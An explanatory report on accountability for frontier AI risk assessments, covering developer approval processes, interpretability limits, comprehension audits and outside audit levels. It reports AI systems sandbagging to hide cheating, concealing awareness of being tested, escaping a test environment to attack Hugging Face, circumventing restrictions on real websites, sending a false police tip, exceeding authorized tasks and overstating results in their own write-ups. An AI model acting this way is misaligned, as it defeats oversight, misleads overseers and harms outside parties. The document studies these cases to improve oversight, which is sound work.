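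A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic covers this possibility in a section of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution. Its stated reason was that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model was hiding its cheating rather than an ability, but it could evidently lower its own score when it had a reason to.

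A developer can measure how good its testers are by hiding abilities in practice models and counting how many the testers find. When testers fail to find an ability in the model being assessed, this is the most useful number to report alongside that result. It may overstate the testers' skill, though, because a planted ability could be easier to find than one that emerged in training.

### What developers say they cannot rule out

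Anthropic acknowledges several of these limits in its conclusions. In its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the previous version's biological safeguards.

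In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own behavior from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had assessed earlier models carefully, so an executive who signed the earlier estimate might have had good grounds for it at the time.

Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical method for getting around Fable 5.1's safeguards. A signer could vouch for that search, but it doesn't settle whether such a method exists, because other people, including some with more time than Anthropic's testers had, may still find one.

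Mowshowitz makes a different objection, to the thresholds themselves. In the biology trial of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that matching the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that this is not enough to put the model in the higher risk category, but asks what number would have been enough. If a company hasn't stated that number in advance, nobody can check whether it applied its threshold correctly, and the signer is vouching for a colleague's judgment. An outside opinion may add little if it rests on the same document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR solely from Anthropic's own report.

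### Reading a model's neurons

If behavior in tests can mislead, it makes sense to look at how the model reaches its answers. The easiest way is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) warns that this may become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

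The alternative is to examine the model's internals, especially its neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text and contributes to the model's next step. For years most researchers thought individual neurons were nearly impossible to interpret, because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Many therefore trained a second model to break the first one's activity into more understandable parts.

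In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Goodfire researcher Cammarata argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, while researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, researchers could interpret fewer than 2% of neurons. Cammarata calls the new claim a working hypothesis and the audits behind it preliminary.

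Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be traced using about as few neurons as parts extracted by a second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of a research program at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. The connection is that it adds the name "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

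Readable neurons can help a signer find problems that tests miss. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap found that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had hidden in the model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. A company that learns this can discount the affected results instead of reporting them at face value.

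Certifying that a model has no hidden problem is much harder. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles. Even if Cammarata is right that nobody understands only 2% to 4% of the poles, that leaves 65,000 to 130,000 of them, and a dangerous behavior might need only a few.

Someone could have a correct label for every neuron a model uses and still be unable to predict how those neurons will combine on a request nobody has tried. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the 90% estimate.

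The labels are also approximate. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports two tests of short descriptions of neurons from another open model. In the first, a judge model used a neuron's description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was 95% accurate, but the comparison was with random text, which made the test fairly easy. In the second, harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. This repaired about 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. That is a good scientific result, but a safety case might depend on the 27% that was not repaired.

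*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular interpretability methods can also give plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found apparent emotional responses in a dead salmon. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods because their training method doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. A signer who receives an interpretability finding should ask whether the analysts ran the same method on a network with nothing to find and on one with a deliberately planted fault.

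Older tools are still better for some jobs. Classifiers trained on labeled examples usually detected harmful text better than the neurons that Shone and Dunlap selected. Most of the neuron results also come from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading labs' unpublished designs, although at least some of the techniques probably do.

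According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at understanding models fully, but over the past year it has moved toward work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't mention. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team. An executive who wants a complete account of a frontier model before signing will probably wait a long time, since neither team is now mainly trying to produce one.

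## Who approves risk assessments at frontier AI companies, and what reaches them?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer approve the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, leadership decides on the advice of an internal group, and at Google DeepMind, committees decide. None of their published frameworks appears to require any individual to attest that the conclusion is right. Approvers also depend on staff who may know less about the work than they used to, because AI now writes most of the new code at these companies.

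### Two approvers at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then criticize it, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Both the report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with developing or releasing the models.

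The two officers then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust normally hear only after the officers have approved, but they must give their own approval if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from everyone else's. This exception is sensible because every company in a race could make the same argument.

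The report must explain whether Anthropic believes that the benefits of its models justify the risks, so the two officers approve a conclusion, which is more than an executive must do for California's privacy filing. But neither officer has to sign a statement attesting that the facts are true or describe how they checked them, and the policy sets no penalty for them if the report is wrong. Under SB 53, the company would be liable for a misleading statement.

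Some of the conclusions are also hard to be sure of. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like." An officer who approves such a finding is mostly accepting colleagues' judgment.

The most useful check in the policy may be the number of people who read the report. At least 200 employees receive it in full, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. In the earlier example, a developer released a retrained model with test results from the previous version. A chief executive would probably miss that, but the engineers who did the retraining might spot it. They can report a suspected violation of the policy anonymously and choose a recipient other than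 the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves the reports and so would have a conflict of interest in handling complaints about them. The board gets a summary of these complaints every quarter.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its main procedures. Such a review can miss flaws in the tests themselves. In its own 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A reviewer could have found the delay by checking dates, but finding the missing techniques, which could have changed the results, takes someone who knows how to test models.

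### OpenAI's advisers and its leadership

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The group may recommend approving a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. "OpenAI Leadership" then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

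An appendix to the April 2025 version of the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, and makes that person responsible for accepting any remaining risk. One person therefore makes the final judgment, but doesn't have to sign anything that outsiders can see. If the chief executive delegates the decision, the public may never learn who made it.

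A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company intends to comply with California and EU law. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. Several officers, including the general counsel and the chief information security officer, may propose changes to the document, but none of them has to vouch for a model's risk assessment.

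Accounts also conflict on how OpenAI now organizes the work underneath. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the report and adds the company's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

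Both accounts put different people in charge of different subjects. Constantin concluded that no single team had the whole picture any longer. If so, OpenAI faces the same danger as the lender whose 12 sub-certifications were all true. A model that could break into a laboratory's computers and also help to design a pathogen would fall partly to the cybersecurity lead and partly to the biology lead. Each could report accurately on their own subject without assessing the combined risk. On OpenAI's account, Jain would presumably have to put their findings together.

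### Committees at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. If a model reaches a capability level that the framework treats as critical, a corporate governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but did not name an officer who makes the decision. Meta's first framework, published the same month, gave the decision to a "leadership team," which could approve a model or ask for further tests or safeguards.

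A committee may well make better decisions than one hurried executive, but it is harder to tell afterwards who decided. Britain gave senior bankers individual responsibilities because of this problem.

Most other developers seem no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. It was often unclear from the frameworks who made the final decision or could veto it.

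Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with a careful but unwritten process would score badly, and companies have revised their frameworks since. Their results still suggest that the gaps in governance would be fairly easy to close. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, and a company can name the person who decides without any advance in the science of AI.

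### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Jain said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

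In this case, the bad results reached someone who could act on them, and the company gave up a planned release, although no law required Jain to certify anything. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If someone had toned down the test results before they reached Jain, the release would have gone ahead and nobody outside would have known. This single case is therefore encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often bad results reach the people who decide on releases.

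In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped from the environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Someone approving a risk assessment in June could have read every monitoring report and still known nothing about the unmonitored runs.

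The company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors all reinforcement learning, and all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This lets staff stop a dangerous run without first persuading an executive. The monitoring is expensive, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

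The attack on Hugging Face also shows that approval before release can come too late, since the models involved were still in testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. If OpenAI adopts this documentation requirement, someone would have to judge a model's risks while the model is still changing. A statement about a half-trained model might be out of date within days, so it would need to specify which version it covers and when the next check is due.

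### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had run into a restriction and found a way around it. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

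In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which treated it as spam (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). It took two months for the incident to be found and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

Suppose an executive had signed a statement in August that, to the best of their knowledge, Haiku 4.5 had never contacted a public authority during testing. If nobody at the company had found the tip yet, the statement would have been honest. Sub-certifications would not have helped, because every subordinate could have honestly signed the same statement. Before relying on "we know of no incidents," a signer should therefore ask how long the company took to notice the last few. If it took two months, the statement is very little evidence that no incidents occurred in the past two months.

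Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". This could shorten the delay considerably, but people would then see only the incidents that another model had flagged.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Also on October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

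The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and a well-meaning employee can mishandle them. But the researchers' fear about their colleagues could be justified even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An engineer who doubts a test result may now decide not to mention it to an outside evaluator for fear of being fired. Executives would lose information too, because an evaluator who hears about a doubt can raise it with them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a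 clear rule on what its staff may tell evaluators.

The following month the company began a pilot in which METR and three other organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) noted that chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, and that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Evaluators who can see less for themselves will have a greater need for employees who feel free to talk.

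### Engineers who no longer read the code

People may not pass on what they know, and they may also know less than their managers assume. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, by the company's own measure. "Leading" means the model does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. A person could do all of that without understanding how the result works.

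Some staff have said this openly. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one had produced, and that people were still reading the code one or two model generations ago.

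Three quotations can't show how common this is, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal. But the speakers work at these companies and had little to gain from admitting this. Any of them might be asked to sign a sub-certification. Someone who barely looks at the code could truthfully certify that it passed its tests, but would struggle to certify that the tests ran on the right data.

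Experimental evidence suggests that relying on AI reduces understanding, at least among people learning something new. In a 2026 study cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. In a quiz afterwards, those with AI averaged 50% and those without averaged 67%. The AI group was weaker at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and was not significantly faster on average. The participants were mostly junior engineers doing a short task, so the results may not apply to experts who have spent years on the systems they now supervise, but they are more worrying for people who have yet to become experts.

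Outsiders can't measure how carefully people review code inside the leading companies, so Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

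Together, these figures suggest that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. Reviewers seem more likely to have run out of time than to have lost interest. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, though, because AI tools may have fixed some of the faults that people used to comment on, and a long block of routine code needs less discussion than a short piece of difficult code. The share of changes that got any human review held up much better, staying at around 80% where there was no sign of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower where there were signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor.

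Reading a model's own account of its work is a poor substitute for reading the work. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

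Epoch's researchers could tell because they knew what the human method achieved. An executive with a two-page summary has no such benchmark. If a model runs the safety tests and drafts the summary, and the engineer who forwards it has not looked at the data, an overstated result could pass through four or five approvals without anyone lying. The errors would also tend to be optimistic, so they would add up in an overall assessment, whereas random mistakes by several teams might partly cancel out.

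### An oral examination for the people who built it

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing staff as well as the product, through comprehension audits in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research about what they did and why. The audit covers a "contribution," such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is accountable for all of it, even if it involved hundreds of AI agents.

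The auditors work inside the company for months, with access to its code, plans and records. They can choose contributions that look important or poorly reviewed, but they pick some at random so that they can draw conclusions about the company as a whole. They study the work without telling the people responsible for it. They call a meeting only once they are ready, at short enough notice to prevent cramming.

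The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask how the contribution works, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and what changed during the work. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. At least one person present must be able to answer adequately on each important point. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so anyone who learned an answer later has to say so.

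A team passes if it shows adequate understanding throughout. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if its understanding has a less critical gap. It fails if it lacks an important piece of knowledge or shows a general lack of understanding of the work. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the team's contribution, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem, and an executive takes responsibility for the fix. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and the company withdraws the affected releases.

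The pause would give managers a strong reason to leave engineers time to read, because a team that wrote part of the training software could delay the company's next model if it failed. Managers would have an equally strong reason to pressure the auditors, so Bodkin and colleagues want a review board to hear appeals, with the pause staying in force until an appeal succeeds. They also want companies to protect individuals from punishment, so that engineers can admit when they don't know something.

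They expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, and cite the flight-simulator experiment on accountability. The experiment is weak support, because warning the pilots made no significant difference. An actual examination, with a release at stake, might have more effect than a warning.

### What 17 audits can show

A company wouldn't need many audits to discover that it had a widespread problem. Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure:

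| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 randomly chosen ones would all pass is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. The auditors would therefore have about a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Seventeen audits every three months is a small burden for a company with thousands of staff.

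The calculation assumes that the auditors recognize a failure when they see one. If clever answers fooled them half the time, they would catch only one contribution in eight, and the probability would fall from 99% to about 90%, which is still quite good.

A run of passes is less informative than the table might suggest. As with the 300 clean tests of a chatbot, the usual 95% bound applies, and 17 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. They are also weak evidence about any particular piece of work. If a company produced 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 17 random audits would leave more than 98% of them unexamined, perhaps including the one the next risk assessment depends on. A signer worried about a specific component would do better to ask the auditors to examine it than to rely on the overall pass rate.

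Audit results could be quite useful for sub-certification. A head of research who signs that "my team understands the changes it made this quarter" currently has little evidence beyond the team's word. If auditors had examined 17 of those changes and failed one, the head of research could report that, and the executive above would know how far to rely on the signature.

No frontier company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading standards as immature and suggest a pilot in which a failure would not stop a release. Few people are qualified to do the questioning, and many of them depend on the goodwill of the companies they would examine. The companies might also loosen the standard to keep up with competitors.

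The proposal also does not require contributors to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behavior beyond what is generally understood in the industry. If it did, probably every team would fail. Contributors must still thoroughly understand the design, the software and the process they followed, and must have analyzed their results carefully. A team could therefore pass by explaining exactly how it trained a model and which tests showed that the model deceived people, even if it could not explain why the model did so.

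## Can outside audits or narrower wording make an attestation reliable?

Outside audits can make attestations about process and accuracy considerably more reliable, mostly by catching careless or selective reporting. They help less with conclusions about risk, because auditors, like the developer's own staff, only partly understand the model. Narrower wording can keep signers from claiming more than the evidence supports, but it helps readers only if signers can't choose what to leave out.

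### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside audits. It proposes that independent experts see a developer's confidential information, check the company's claims against it, and compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits, and many of the other contributors work for organizations that might carry them out.

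The plan has four "AI Assurance Levels". The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they could conclude | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | $300,000 to $600,000 |
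| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and records of computing power, and internal messages about safety | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
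| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In an earlier example, a developer tested a model in March, trained it further and released the new version in May with the March results. A level 1 auditor trusts most of what the company says. If the company supplied the March version, the auditor could confirm that it was harmless without learning that customers were using a different one. A level 2 auditor checks that the model examined is the one in use, so they should catch the mistake.

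Level 2 auditors also rerun some of the company's tests. If they pick 20 out of 200 at random, they have only a 10% chance of including any particular one, so they are much more likely to discover habitual sloppiness than a single false result. They also still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. Levels 3 and 4 largely drop that assumption. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 might one day verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

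They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and the top two levels no earlier than 2027. They counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first level 1 audits.

Moving to a higher audit level does more to stop a company from misleading its auditors than to explain the model. Even at level 3, uncertainties remain, including unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for aligning models. An auditor with complete access might well notice something the developer missed, but would otherwise understand the model about as well as the developer's own researchers do.

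### What auditors can settle

Auditors are good at checking a procedure against the records of what staff did, or a safety report against the original test results. These checks don't require knowing how the model works, and they cover most of the claims in a process attestation and many of those in an accuracy attestation.

An auditor has no record against which to check a conclusion about risk, such as a developer's estimate of a 1% chance that its model would sabotage safety research. The auditor can criticize the reasoning and ask for better tests, but this only provides a second opinion. That opinion may not be very independent, since a model that recognizes the developer's tests may recognize the auditor's too.

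Outside auditors can use tests that the developer has never seen. In August 2026, AVERI tested one of Google's models in what Google DeepMind (2026) called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of its class. Encrypted test questions and model parameters went into a sealed computing environment, which hid the parameters from AVERI and the questions from Google. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a fast and cheap model, and AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. Google's own services also verified that the environment was secure. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a score, so the public learned that the method is feasible but not how the model performed.

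An accurate audit can also leave out something important. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the messages that the AI agents had left for one another. But METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude how the behavior arose during training. In its own account, published the same day, OpenAI said that cheating had become increasingly frequent in a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and acknowledged that training had then reinforced it. An executive could therefore cite METR when attesting to what the agents did, but would have to rely on OpenAI's staff for the cause.

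MINT Research also describes a proposal from Apollo Research to let outsiders examine training, including unfinished versions of the model, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo thinks a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and disappear from view before release. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it hopes to carry out these assessments, but the gap in METR's review is a good argument for doing them.

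At present, developers mostly decide what outsiders may see. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate." Draft EU rules would give the European Commission's evaluators access to model parameters, hosting systems and anything else a developer's employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the draft because testing from the outside cannot detect some risks.

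### The AEF-1 conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations in its AEF-1 standard. Evaluators must have adequate access and the freedom to choose their own methods, and their pay must not depend on the results. They must also disclose conflicts of interest, what they tested, and any limits on what they could see or publish.

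SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published how it applies it. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, so it can measure what the model could do if someone got around them. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out trade secrets, but they can't remove bad results. When SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

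That last practice especially helps a signer. Without it, an executive reading a favorable report with two missing pages can't tell whether those pages contained a dangerous recipe or the main reason for doubt. But an evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still be bad at bringing out a model's abilities, so a signer also needs to know how well the evaluator has done on models with known faults.

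### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to its board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, the systems around it (such as security and monitoring), and governance (such as who can stop a release).

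They find that model audits provide the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. These audits also cost the most and delay releases the most, and their findings go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits are cheap, and their findings stay valid much longer. A company that wants lasting assurance at a low price may therefore be tempted to audit its governance instead of its models, even though this gives less direct evidence about dangerous abilities.

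Some of those things matter a great deal, though. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wasn't monitoring every training run in which models used tools. An internal auditor could have found that gap by comparing a list of training runs with a list of monitored ones, without any expertise in neural networks.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The company can restrict its most sensitive information to a few employees while the specialists add expertise and some independence. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must already make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages its risks adequately, but the code doesn't require an internal audit team.

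Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. That seems right for the public, who have little reason to trust an auditor the company employs. But the executive who signs mainly needs accurate information, and an internal auditor who can attend any meeting may find out more than an outsider on a three-week contract.

### Who pays, and who is available

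Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to models, even when they refuse developers' money. AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six companies. METR has also received model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about losing access to the next model, which could hurt it more than losing a fee.

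Brundage has suggested that the industry could pool its funding for audits, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. He also considers payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate risks, but doesn't recommend any one arrangement because there is so little evidence.

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues described in a 2013 paper. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Others were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and other inspectors sometimes repeated their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that payment alone made the difference. Repeating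 an AI audit would also be harder than repeating a measurement of chimney smoke. Still, the results are a strong reason not to let AI developers choose their auditors.

Auditors could sign their own work too. Brundage and colleagues cite a British study which found that financial audits improved after lead auditors had to sign in their own names. An auditor's signature might work better than an executive's, because the auditor has done or supervised the checking.

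A shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle to outside audits than money. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. At the time, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo had 15 to 20. If a dozen developers each needed ten auditors for six months a year, they would need the equivalent of 60 full-time staff, a large share of a workforce that also has research to do.

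These experts also move between the companies and the people who oversee them. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's frontier law, one contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. Banning such moves would shrink an already small field. Brundage and colleagues would instead let a developer's recent employees work on narrow technical questions, but not lead an audit. They also suggest training academics as auditors.

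Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for building trusted institutions, modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, before a disaster forces their creation. Illinois's audits of large developers begin in 2028, which leaves little time. If the law creates demand for audits faster than people can learn to do them, the audits will probably be rushed.

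Outside audits can also be too slow. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so a four-month audit would end after the next model had come out.

### Opinions with exceptions

Financial auditors express doubt in standard ways. If they find a company's accounts fair, they give an unqualified opinion. If the accounts are fair apart from a particular problem, they give a qualified opinion, which names the problem after the words "except for." An adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are misleading. Auditors who couldn't get enough evidence may have to issue a disclaimer, which means they express no opinion.

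An executive signing an AI risk assessment could use similar options. Suppose a regulator asks the lender's executive to sign the sentence "We have assessed our credit model, and it is accurate, fair and safe." The sentence combines all three kinds of attestation and sets no limits on any of them. Separated, they might look like this:

| Form | Wording | Evidence the signer needs |
|---|---|---|
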